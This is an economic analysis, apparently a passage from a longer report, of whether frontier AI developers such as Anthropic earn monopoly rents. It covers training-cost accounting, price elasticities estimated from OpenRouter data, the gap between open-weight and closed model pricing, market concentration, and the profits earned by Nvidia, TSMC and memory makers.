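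Frontier models appear to have short lives. Anthropic earned most of its third-quarter revenue from models released in the previous six months or so. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for four months. Based on estimates by Sevilla and colleagues, it would have taken ten months to repay the research that OpenAI paid for just before its release, without any return for investors. But some of that research also helped OpenAI build later models. Software, data and lessons from failed experiments outlast the model they were first used for, so assuming one lifetime for all development spending is probably too short for some of it and too long for the rest.

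If one-third of Anthropic's compute served customers, as assumed earlier, its accounts imply that it spent roughly $3.7 billion on training compute in the second quarter of 2026 and $6.6 billion in the third. The accounts deduct the whole $6.6 billion from third-quarter revenue and show an operating loss of $0.57 billion. If instead the second quarter's training produced the models on sale in the third, and those models were worthless by the end of that quarter, the charge would be $3.7 billion plus about $0.1 billion for a 15 percent annual return. The loss would then become a profit of about $2.2 billion, or 13 percent of revenue. If the value of training spending lasts two quarters, the profit is about $2.8 billion.

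These figures include the $6.6 billion as an asset valued at cost. If the models it paid for sell badly, the asset is worth less and the figures greatly overstate profit. The figures also treat researchers' salaries as a running cost. Capitalising those salaries too would raise profit further while the research staff is growing.

### The dispute over chip lives

Chips raise the same question of lifetime for their owners, mostly Google and the other cloud providers. Kshirsagar (2025), in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, argued that AI chips last one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five or six. He cited an unnamed Google architect's estimate that heavily used chips survive one or two years, or three at most. He also cited the speed of Nvidia's newer GB200, which answers requests four to five times as fast as the H100.

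This evidence is thin. The estimate of physical life comes from one anonymous engineer. A faster new chip lowers the value of an old one, but the owner will keep running the old chip as long as its output sells for more than the cost of power and space, which can be a long time during a shortage. The accounting gap may also be smaller than the headline figure. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper from the same project, lists accounting lives of four years at Google, five at Amazon and Meta, and four to six at Microsoft.

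The draft's example is a company that invests $100 billion a year, half of it in computing hardware. Depreciation on one year's hardware is $16.7 billion a year if it is spread over three years and $8.3 billion if it is spread over six. If the company keeps spending at that rate, the gap between total annual depreciation under the two schedules grows to $25 billion in the third year and then shrinks. By the sixth year, depreciation is $50 billion under both, because the company is replacing as much hardware as it writes off. A long accounting life therefore raises reported profits most while spending is growing, as it is now.

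The draft's headline estimate, that by 2030 the industry will fall more than $1.5 trillion a year short of the revenue it requires, is not reliable. It divides a year's capital spending of up to $350 billion by a required return of 15 to 20 percent. But revenue of about $400 billion, plus running costs, would repay $350 billion with a 15 percent return.

Developers that rent their chips, as Anthropic mostly does, bear this cost only through the rental price. Kshirsagar worries that cloud companies with understated costs will rent to their partners too cheaply, letting the partners win customers at prices that will not last. Part of a developer's economic profit would then be a subsidy, which would disappear when the rent rose to cover the chips' true cost.

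### Can accounts show a true rate of return?

In 1983 Franklin Fisher and John McGowan attacked the common practice of inferring monopoly from a company's accounting rate of return, which is its profit divided by the book value of its assets. They showed that this generally differs from the economic rate of return, which is the internal rate of return on the company's investments. The gap depends on the company's growth rate, its depreciation method and how an investment's income is spread over its life. In their examples, investments with a true return of 15 percent could produce an accounting return of almost 26 percent.

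Suppose the invented firm builds a new model every year and each model lasts two years. For every dollar spent on development, a model brings in 61.5 cents above serving costs in each of those years, a return of 15 percent. If the firm spends 70 every year and deducts it immediately, its accounts show a yearly profit of 16.1. If it spent 70 last year and 210 this year, the accounts show a loss of 37.8 this year. In both cases the true return is 15 percent and economic profit is zero. The 16.1 is just the return that investors require on the models the firm owns.

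Long and Ravenscraft (1983), in *The Usefulness of Accounting Profit Data*, replied for the US Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau that Fisher and McGowan's examples were extreme. Fisher and McGowan had used 15 percent as a typical return on assets, but that was the return on shareholders' equity. The return on total assets was 7.8 percent, and using it cut the largest error from 10.9 percentage points to 3.9. Most firms also used a simpler depreciation method that produced smaller errors. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.79 between accounting and economic returns in nine industries chosen because the two were likely to diverge. Random errors in the accounts should also make the link between concentration and profit harder to detect, so they could not have created the link that researchers had found.

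Long and Ravenscraft's defence works best for statistical studies of many firms. They accepted that somebody has to check a single figure used as evidence in an antitrust case, and that the differences were large in some industries, such as pharmaceuticals. Frontier AI firms resemble drug companies in this respect, and they are growing much faster. Long and Ravenscraft preferred profit as a share of sales, which is closer to the Lerner index. Fisher (1987), in *On the Misuse of the Profits-Sales Ratio to Infer Monopoly Power*, replied that this ratio is also unreliable because it still depends on how economists value capital.

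Regulators have tried to correct the measure. When the British regulator Ofcom investigated the pay-television company Sky, its consultants calculated an internal rate of return over a limited period, counting the value of Sky's assets at the start as money paid out and their value at the end as money received. The result is only as accurate as those two valuations. If the invented firm starts the year with a model worth 70 and earns 80 above serving costs, its return is 14 percent if the model ends the year worthless and 64 percent if it is still worth 35.

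### Judging the winners by the whole field

A high return can also be the reward for a risky investment that would usually fail. Rajgopal and colleagues warned that their estimates include only the technology companies whose risky investments succeeded. In *The Intangible Gap*, Xiaolan, Zhang and Zhang (2026) give language models as an example of innovation with highly skewed outcomes.

Suppose ten developers each spend 70 on a model. A successful model earns 80 a year above serving costs for two years, and a failed one earns nothing. Each successful developer earns an internal rate of return of about 78 percent, far above the 15 percent that investors require. If only five of the ten succeed, the group earns about 9 percent, which is less than investors require. If six succeed, the group earns about 24 percent. A regulator who looked only at the successful developers would find a 78 percent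 return in either case.

To measure the return across all entrants, researchers would have to include investment in developers that closed, sold at a low price or gave up on frontier models. Once those losses are included, the required return should cover only the risk that investors can't avoid by backing many developers, because otherwise failure would be counted twice. Researchers who study only the winners must allow for the chance of failure in some other way.

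Past risk also can't justify every later profit. Anthropic's early investors took a large risk that the company would never have a competitive model. Now that it has customers, data and experienced staff, its next model is less likely to fail completely. If nine in ten new models succeeded and the successful ones still earned 78 percent, the failures would explain little of that return, and economists would have to ask why other developers had not entered the market.

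### What a share price can show

Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $9.7 billion in 2025, and its filings show operating expenses of $34.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If all this spending, even on electricity, had bought assets that still held their full value, Anthropic's capital would be worth $44 billion, or about 2 percent of its market value. Adding the $81.3 billion from the share sale brings the total to about 6 percent. Even large errors in measuring models and data could not account for the rest.

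Anthropic's valuation is therefore reasonably strong evidence that investors expect economic profits, with returns far above the required rate for many years. Growth alone would not justify the price, because a new model that earns only its required return adds no more value than it costs to build. But the price doesn't show where the profits would come from. A lasting lead over less efficient rivals would produce the same price as a market that rivals couldn't enter. So would a one-in-ten chance that Anthropic becomes worth $20 trillion, though at those odds it would probably lose most of its current value.

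The returns that shareholders earn after buying are even less informative. In the Sky investigation, Professor Grout argued that Sky's total shareholder return did not support the finding that the company was highly profitable. *BSkyB's profitability in context of Ofcom market investigation*, by the consultants Oxera, rejected this way of assessing economic returns. Share prices already include the profits that investors expect. If Anthropic had a secure monopoly and everyone knew it, people who bought its shares at $111.50 would still earn only an ordinary return, because the price would already have given the value of the monopoly to earlier owners.

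## Do prices, customers and new entrants show market power?

Anthropic's share price suggests that investors expect large profits, but it doesn't show what would stop rivals from taking them. Customers' behaviour is better evidence of market power. If many customers would leave after a small price rise, a firm has little power over its price. Economists can estimate how customers respond to prices and use that to calculate the markup, without an output elasticity or a value for the firm's capital. They can also compare prices with the cost of serving a similar model, and watch what happens when new competitors arrive.

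### From customers' reactions to a markup

Let e be the size of the price elasticity of demand. A firm that sells one product at the most profitable price has a Lerner index of 1/e, which rearranges to

markup = e / (e − 1)

An elasticity of 5 gives a markup of 1.25, as it did for the furniture maker, and an elasticity of 2 gives a markup of 2. When the elasticity is close to 1, a small error in estimating it changes the markup a lot. An elasticity of 1.2 gives a markup of 6, while 1.1 gives 11. The rule doesn't work below 1, because a firm whose customers reacted so little could raise its price, collect more revenue and serve fewer tokens, so it would not have stopped at its present price.

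The rule changes if a company sells several models, because some customers who abandon one will move to another that it also sells. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, allow for this with

Lerner index = 1 / (λ(1 − S) + ε)

Here λ measures how readily buyers switch models when a price changes, S is the developer's share of the whole market, and ε measures how much the buyers who stay reduce their usage. If λ is 3 and ε is zero, a developer with 2 percent of the market has a markup of about 1.5, and a developer with 40 percent has a markup of 2.25.

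Economists can also use the single-product rule to infer an elasticity from a reported margin. An 85 percent serving margin, the figure reported for Anthropic, implies an elasticity of about 1.2 if every token costs the same to serve. PitchBook's 44 percent implies 2.3. A good estimate of the elasticity would show which margin is more plausible.

### Why an elasticity of 1.1 doesn't mean a markup of 11

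*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Its elasticities come from OpenRouter and cover only open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that any company can run the models and sell access. Several companies host the same model at different prices, so the researchers could study price while holding the model constant. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) published a revised version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

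Across all models and hosts on the same day, a 1 percent higher price went with 0.55 percent fewer tokens. This understates how strongly customers respond to price, because better models cost more and also attract more customers. Among hosts of the same model, the drop was 1.08 percent. It was 1.11 percent after allowing for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity.

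Putting 1.1 into the markup rule would imply that a host charging $1.10 for a million tokens spends 10 cents producing them. That is hard to believe when a host may have twenty competitors selling the same model, and Demirer and colleagues didn't draw that conclusion. They were studying whether cheaper tokens would raise total spending on computing, and concluded that this was unlikely in the short run.

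The estimate is too imprecise for the rule in any case. Its standard error of 0.22 gives a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, which is consistent with any markup of 2.9 or more. It also measures reactions over days, whereas the rule needs the full response. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's buyers take weeks to change models. About 12 percent of the eventual response to a price change comes in the first week, and 40 percent by the fourth. If the full elasticity were 5, an estimate from the first week alone would be 0.6. Changing hosts is probably quicker than changing models, so the error in Demirer and colleagues' estimate may be smaller. Some of the response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which often chooses the host, partly on price.

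The estimate is even less informative about Claude or GPT, because hosts of a closed model nearly always charge the same price as its developer, so researchers have almost no price differences to study.

Zhang and colleagues estimated demand for closed and open models together, using weekly sales of 261 model versions between February 2024 and May 2026. After allowing for capability, speed and developer, they found an elasticity of about 0.7, which is inconsistent with the pricing rule. Expensive models probably have advantages that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Avoiding this problem requires price changes unrelated to quality. Zhang and colleagues tried using January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released two very cheap models. But competitors hardly changed their prices, and the same calculation gave similar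 results for periods without a comparable event. They therefore treat 0.7 as a description of how sales differ between expensive and cheap models.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, has the same problem in a simpler form. It found that models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage, and it treats this as evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have pricing power. If customers really responded so little to price, Anthropic could double its prices and lose only about 4 percent of its usage, and it would have done so already.

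The data are more informative about quality. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in capability multiplies a model's share of programming usage by about 20, but its share of trivia questions by less than 2. The developer of the best programming model can therefore probably charge well above cost until a rival catches up, while a better model gives a developer much less room to do so in trivia.

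### Who loses customers when a new model arrives?

New releases show which models customers treat as substitutes. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025) tracks OpenRouter usage around three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers moved to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while usage of OpenAI's, DeepSeek's and Meta's models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring in new usage without taking it from other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet ($1.25 against $3 per million input tokens) and scored higher on a coding benchmark (72.9 percent against 60.4), but Claude still had more usage.

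Fradkin concluded that customers see the models as different products, so a developer can charge a markup without always having the best model. If customers who leave one Claude model mostly switch to another Claude model, Anthropic loses little by raising the first one's price.

Rivals matter more over a longer period. Zhang and colleagues followed 28 frontier versions for almost a year after launch and found that the typical version lost 91 percent of its token share. About four-fifths of the loss went to newer versions from other developers, and between a tenth and a third went to the developer's own newer versions, depending on how closely a developer's models substitute for one another.

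Both findings can be right. Upgrades by loyal customers show up in usage data immediately, while losses to dozens of rival releases are gradual. In a fast-growing market, a rival can also lose share without its token usage falling, which Fradkin's comparison of usage levels would miss. The year-long evidence is more relevant to whether market power lasts, and it suggests that a developer can't rely on keeping its customers if it stops improving its models.

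### The price of a model anyone can run

If several companies can download and serve the same open-weight model, they should undercut one another until its price is close to the cost of serving it. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, used the lowest price for each model as a rough measure of marginal cost. The cheapest host of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters charged $0.20 per million tokens. Across nine models, the lowest prices per million tokens fitted a formula of $0.03 plus $0.02 for every ten billion parameters.

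OpenAI originally charged $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4. MIRI assumed the model cost as much to serve as a conventional model with 950 billion parameters. The formula based on the cheapest host's prices put OpenAI's markup at about 18. Using Microsoft Azure's prices instead gave 2, and using those of Together AI, a specialist host, gave 4.5. MIRI itself guessed that the markup was between 1 and 10. The calculation assumes that serving a model cost the same in 2023 as in early 2025, by which time hosts had found cheaper ways to do it.

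The benchmark is also rough because prices for the same model vary widely. The most expensive host of the Llama model charged $2.90, more than fourteen times the lowest price. The cheapest hosts may be losing money to attract customers, or running a compressed version of the model. The expensive ones may be faster or have few customers. Some buyers choose a cloud company because they already have a contract with it.

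Demirer and colleagues compared open and closed models with the same benchmark scores and found that the open ones cost about 90 percent less. If hosts of open models sold at cost and closed models cost the same to serve, the closed models' markup would be 10. In general,

closed model's markup = price ratio × open host's markup / cost ratio

where both ratios compare the closed model with the open one. The table uses a price ratio of 10 and assumed values for the rest.

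| Cost of serving the closed model, relative to the open one | Markup if hosts of open models sell at cost | Markup if their own markup is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 | 15 |
| 3 times as high | 3.3 | 5 |
| 10 times as high | 1 | 1.5 |

Frontier developers rarely disclose the size of their models, so outsiders don't know which row applies. Models with similar scores can have very different serving costs. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

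A difference in quality or trust doesn't reduce the markup in the same way. If a bank pays ten times as much for Claude because it trusts Anthropic with its data, or because Claude handles long tasks better than its benchmark scores suggest, Claude still costs the same to serve. The markup falls only if Anthropic has to spend more on each customer to earn that trust, for example on security and support.

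A large price gap between closed and open-weight models doesn't prove monopoly rent either. Companies that host an open-weight model don't have to pay for its development, so a closed developer that charged the same price would earn little or nothing towards developing its next model.

List prices may also exaggerate the gap. Heavy users pay less per token, according to the Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* (2026). Demirer and colleagues couldn't see the discounts developers give for repeated prompts. These can be large for coding agents that send the same instructions many times.

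Even so, many customers prefer the expensive models. Open models' share of OpenRouter usage rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. MIT Sloan reported that the economist Frank Nagle and a colleague estimated customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models wherever they are the better choice. They put the whole market at more than $35 billion. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching and assumes that the cheaper models would work equally well.

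### Cheaper tokens, steadier flagships

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. They attribute such declines to smaller models that perform as well as larger ones, more efficient hardware and software, and competition, according to passages of the 2026 version that asator reproduces in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

Falling prices don't show that markups are falling, because costs are falling too. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of quality drops by about 71 percent a year. If Anthropic's prices fell by that much while its serving margin rose from 38 to 70 percent, as SemiAnalysis estimated, its cost of serving must have fallen by about 86 percent, and its markup, the ratio of price to cost, must have roughly doubled.

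Most of the decline comes from new models, because developers seldom cut the prices of old ones. In a typical week, hosts changed the price of 5.5 percent of open-weight models but only 1.8 percent of closed ones. When a better rival appears, a closed model tends to lose customers while its price stays the same. Its developer may prefer to use scarce chips for a newer model, or may not want a cheap old model to compete with the newer one.

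In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) divided models into price tiers. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, but showed no clear trend among flagship models, which Du defined as those costing more than $5 per million input tokens. This definition explains part of the lack of a trend among flagships, because a model whose price falls below $5 drops out of the tier.

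Developers also tend to sell a better model at the old price. Anthropic charged almost the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers switch to more capable models too, so the average price they paid for input tokens stayed near $1 per million through 2025. But flagship prices can fall quickly. Goldstein and Salib point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, which was more capable.

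Models that reason at length before answering show how briefly a lead can support a high price. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first such model. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered R1 at $0.55, 96 percent less. Du takes this as proof that o1's price reflected market power, since nobody could sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. R1 does show that reasoning can be sold for less than $15, but o1 may have been larger and more expensive to run. By the next quarter, reasoning models in Du's data again cost 23 times as much as other models.

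### Few firms, changing leaders

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Du calculates that the index for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, but the four largest firms together still had 81 percent. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, using 2,500 as the threshold for high concentration. The American competition agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so by their standard the market is still highly concentrated.

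Concentration is a poor guide to price in this market. On OpenRouter, translation was the most concentrated use that Demirer and colleagues studied, with a concentration index of nearly 8,000, but its users paid only $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation. Many cheap models can probably translate well enough to keep the leading one from raising its price much.

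The leaders also change often. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60 percent of OpenRouter's usage, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each led the market at some point that year. But nearly all the new entrants developed open-weight models. The number of open-weight developers reached 75, while the number of closed developers stayed at 10 from April to December. This suggests that entering the market is much easier than joining the firms that charge the highest prices.

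A developer's market position lasts longer than any of its models. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier model version loses half its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks and 96 percent in a year. A developer that moves ahead with a new release loses only 40 to 50 percent of its lead over the other leading developers in a year, and keeps much of the revenue through its later models. If there is lasting market power, it therefore belongs to the developer, which has to keep paying for new models to preserve it.

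A typical model version's dollar revenue on OpenRouter fell by only 8 percent in its first year, because OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' own revenue, the fall would have been 67 to 78 percent. Zhang and colleagues applied their depreciation rates to estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 finances. Anthropic's revenue after serving costs did not cover the loss in value of its models, and OpenAI's did so only if they ignored the cost of serving free users. At the slower rates that official statistics use for software, both companies' revenue covered the loss.

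### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) found fierce competition among AI developers but argued that economies of scale in compute, data and talent may concentrate the market over time. They also warned that the market could tip, meaning that one firm's lead would become self-reinforcing. Their case for concentration is more about the future than the present. A summary, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, cites their evidence that prices were close to those of firms selling identical products and that a newcomer reached the top in 17 months.

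Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They estimate that training a frontier model costs around $1 billion, compared with perhaps $5 billion a year to serve OpenAI's users and $13 billion in revenue. On those numbers, one firm could train a model and serve everyone for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model and shared the customers would spend $7 billion, or 17 percent more. But this understates the cost advantage of having a single firm, because a single training run is only part of what a developer spends. If each firm instead spent $5 billion, which is Sevilla and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI's research before GPT-5, two firms would spend 50 percent more than one.

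Goldstein and Salib's argument about imitation is stronger. The cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so copying a $1 billion model would cost about $125 million two years later. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, which was better than GPT-4. GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million excludes earlier research. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's published method.

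Developers behind the frontier limit what leading firms can charge for last year's abilities, but they may catch up too late to limit the price of the newest ones. Goldstein and Salib put open-weight models about six months behind the frontier. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, before open-weight models catch up. During those months, only other frontier developers can hold its prices down, and Goldstein and Salib count three or four such firms.

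Goldstein and Salib also disagree with scholars who expect data to lock in the leaders. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania has argued that the first successful product gathers the best data from its users, which improves the product and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib respond that developers now improve models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with answers a computer can check. They call user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant" to this process. This claim seems too strong for coding agents, because a record of which changes programmers accepted could be useful for training. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again as models learn tasks that developers can't simulate.

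Their last argument is that no single firm can serve everyone because customers have different tastes. Some prefer Claude's personality, for example, and others find ChatGPT better at mathematics. These differences make a monopoly less likely, but they also give each developer some power over its own price, as Chamberlin explained. The evidence against a single dominant firm is therefore much stronger than the evidence against high markups.

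### What keeps customers from leaving?

A business can switch models on OpenRouter by changing one line of text, but it also has to test the new model on its own work, rewrite its prompts and check for new kinds of mistakes. Suppose this costs $30,000 and a rival would halve the customer's bill. A company that spends $200,000 a month on tokens would recover the cost in about nine days. One that spends $1,000 a month would need five years, so its supplier could charge far more than a rival without losing the customer.

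In Azure's records, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month in mid-2025, and most of the rest relied on one model for over 90 percent of their usage. This could mean that switching is difficult, or that each firm has found the model it likes best. The records are also very incomplete, because Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time and a firm could have been using Claude elsewhere.

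On OpenRouter, where switching is easiest, a new frontier version typically becomes one of an application's ten most used models within a week of reaching the platform. Coding applications replace old models fastest. Large companies that negotiate their own contracts don't appear in these data and probably switch more slowly.

Switching between models is becoming easier with routers, services that send each request to whichever model suits it. Stripe, a payments company, agreed in August 2026 to buy one of them, OpenRouter, for more than $8 billion, according to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026). Companies want a second supplier in case a model becomes unavailable. In Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026), a software executive recalled a large company's technology chief learning late on a Friday that a model behind an important process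 might be unavailable on Monday. Fortune also reports that routing isn't easy. If routers raised the elasticity of demand from 1.25 to 2, the most profitable price would fall from 5 times marginal cost to 2 times. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) treats low switching costs as one of the conditions for AI to deliver the productivity gains that economists expect.

If customers were firmly locked in, developers could attract them with a low price and raise it later. Zhang and colleagues found two prominent cases of this on OpenRouter. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek did the same with V4 Flash in August 2026, both after many customers had adopted the models at promotional prices. Such increases are uncommon, however, and most closed models keep their launch price until the developer retires them, typically after 16 months. The remaining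 customers then have to test a replacement, and a rival's model may be no harder to adopt than the developer's own successor.

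## How much of the rent goes to the suppliers of compute?

A developer can earn a thin margin because it has little power over its customers or because its suppliers have power over it. The compute costs an AI firm records can include profits for the cloud company that rents out the chips, the company that designed them and the factories that made them. The invented firm with the expensive model lost 0.5 on revenue of 100 after paying its investors their required return. Suppose it spent 70 on compute, and 40 percent of that was economic profit for its suppliers. The suppliers would then earn an economic profit of 28 on a model whose developer earned none. An investigator who looked only at the developer's accounts would wrongly conclude that competition had removed the rents.

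### Following one dollar

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory chips that feed data to them. Cloud companies buy the finished machines, provide buildings and electricity, and rent out the computing.

For the quarter ended October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a margin of 66.9 percent. TSMC's operating margin for July to September was 58.7 percent (박 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*), and SK Hynix's was 80 percent (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

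The table shows where a dollar goes when a developer rents Nvidia machines. Cloud companies publish one margin for all their services, so the 25 percent and the amounts in the first column are assumptions.

| | Receives (cents) | Operating margin | Operating profit (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 100 | 25% (assumed) | 25.0 |
| Nvidia | 50 | 66.9% | 33.5 |
| TSMC | 5 | 58.7% | 2.9 |
| Memory makers | 5 | 80% (SK Hynix) | 4.0 |

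The operating profits add up to 65 cents. Nvidia earns the largest share, however its suppliers divide theirs. Its cost of sales is 25.2 percent of its revenue, so its suppliers together receive at most 12.6 of the 50 cents. Even at SK Hynix's margin, they would earn only 10 cents in profit. Memory makers do earn more than this from the server memory and storage that cloud companies buy directly.

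Part of the 65 cents is the ordinary return on capital. If the cloud company writes off its machines over five years at 50 cents a year, it paid $2.50 for them and has $1.25 tied up on average. Investors who require a 10 to 15 percent return would want 13 to 19 of its 25 cents, before any return on the buildings. If the chips last only three years, the hardware costs 83 cents a year and the cloud company loses money.

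Nvidia needs little physical capital, but it has paid over many years for its designs and software. Suppose these are worth five years of operating expenses at the current rate, or $184 billion. A 15 percent annual return on that would take only $6.9 billion of its $77.5 billion for the quarter. TSMC's factories are expensive, but even if it had $300 billion of capital on which investors required 10 percent a year, the return would take $7.5 billion of its quarterly operating profit of about $27.4 billion.

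After these deductions, the suppliers' economic profit is 35 to 50 cents of each dollar, most of it Nvidia's. At that rate, $3.5 billion to $4.9 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill would have been rent for its suppliers, in a quarter when Anthropic made an operating loss. The estimate is rough, partly because Anthropic also uses chips that Amazon, Google and AMD design (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

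### Shortage or monopoly?

Scarcity rents fade once rivals have had time to build more capacity, while monopoly rents last.

The memory makers' profits look mostly like scarcity rent, because SK Hynix is expanding, which a company that wanted to keep memory scarce would not do. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. It plans to bring its newest factory, in Cheongju, to full capacity by the end of 2026 and to invest much more in 2027 (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*).

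The memory industry used to swing between boom and bust, but *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a move to long-term contracts. SK Hynix has signed them with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The price follows the market within an agreed range, so the minimum price could keep profits high after the shortage ends. Collusion is also possible with so few makers, and Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices. But high prices are weak evidence of collusion now, since a shortage would raise them anyway.

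TSMC's profits are harder to classify. AI chips used 9 percent of the output of its 3-nanometre process in 2025, and SemiAnalysis expected them to take 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that TSMC and Nvidia ration their output instead of raising prices until demand matches supply, and think they do this to build a bigger market for later. If so, TSMC is giving up some of its scarcity rent to the customers who get an allocation. But few companies can make chips this advanced in large numbers, so TSMC would probably keep high profits after the shortage. Some of its margin is also a quasi-rent that repays the cost of developing each new process. Its gross margin fell from the previous quarter as it shipped more 2-nanometre chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

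Nvidia shows the strongest signs of monopoly rent. It owns none of the scarce factories, so if its profits came only from a shortage, the makers of wafers and memory could raise their prices until they had taken most of the gain. Nvidia's gross margin rose only from 73.4 to 74.8 percent in a year when its revenue doubled. Its profits more likely come from chips that are better for many purposes and from the years of software developers have written for them. Demsetz would call some of this profit a reward for efficiency, but it has lasted because rivals find these advantages hard to match.

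Nvidia's commitments to buy future supply rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At the pace of purchases its forecast implies, these commitments would cover more than ten quarters. The contracts protect Nvidia against shortages and leave less capacity for new chip designers. Nvidia also forecasts that its gross margin will fall by about three points next quarter, to 71 to 72 percent. The drop, worth roughly $4 billion, could mean that suppliers are taking a larger share or that a new generation of chips costs more to make at first.

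### The price of computing at short notice

Anthropic said that its $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, but it did not say how much more. Much of the $5.0 billion may have gone to SpaceX, since payments of $1.25 billion a month would come to $3.75 billion over the quarter.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the gap. If short-term compute cost 1.5 times the contract price, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under contract. Revenue per dollar of compute would then have been 2.07 instead of 1.72, close to the second quarter's 2.08. A premium of about 50 percent could therefore explain the whole fall, if nothing else had changed. But Anthropic also cut some prices, which points to a smaller premium, and it was probably already renting some short-term capacity in the second quarter,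 which points to a larger one.

The remaining $4.86 billion of compute came from cheaper contracts, so its recorded cost understates its value. Similarly, a tenant on an old lease in a city where rents have risen pays less than the flat is now worth, and the difference is a scarcity rent that the landlord has given up. The table shows what all of Anthropic's third-quarter compute would have cost at the short-term price, under different assumptions about the premium.

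| Short-term price relative to contract price | Compute at short-term prices ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 9.9 | 1.72 | −0.6 |
| 1.25 times | 11.1 | 1.53 | −1.8 |
| 1.5 times | 12.3 | 1.38 | −3.0 |
| 2 times | 14.7 | 1.15 | −5.4 |

At 1.5 times, the contracts saved Anthropic $2.4 billion in one quarter. A researcher who used the recorded costs would include that saving in the margin and might mistake it for evidence of power over customers. But the saving came from signing contracts before the price rose, so Anthropic would have earned it even if it had charged the same as its rivals. Using the short-term price also lowers the highest earlier estimate of the third-quarter markup from 5.2 to 4.1.

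The markup should use the short-term price of compute, because that is the marginal cost. The contract price is the right one for judging whether investors got back what they paid, and by that measure the $2.4 billion is a real profit.

Some of the premium is compensation for risk rather than scarcity rent. A supplier that lets a customer leave at short notice may be left with idle machines, and it would charge for that risk even if chips were plentiful. But Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that the price of renting without a commitment rose even for Nvidia's older Hopper chips. Aging chips should get cheaper, so the shortage must account for part of the gap.

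Anthropic's supply agreements with SpaceX will soon cost about $3.1 billion a month, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Neither side can give notice until the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity in its own dedicated data centres. If it succeeds, its revenue per dollar of compute will rise, which will look like growing market power in its accounts even if customers are no more loyal than before.

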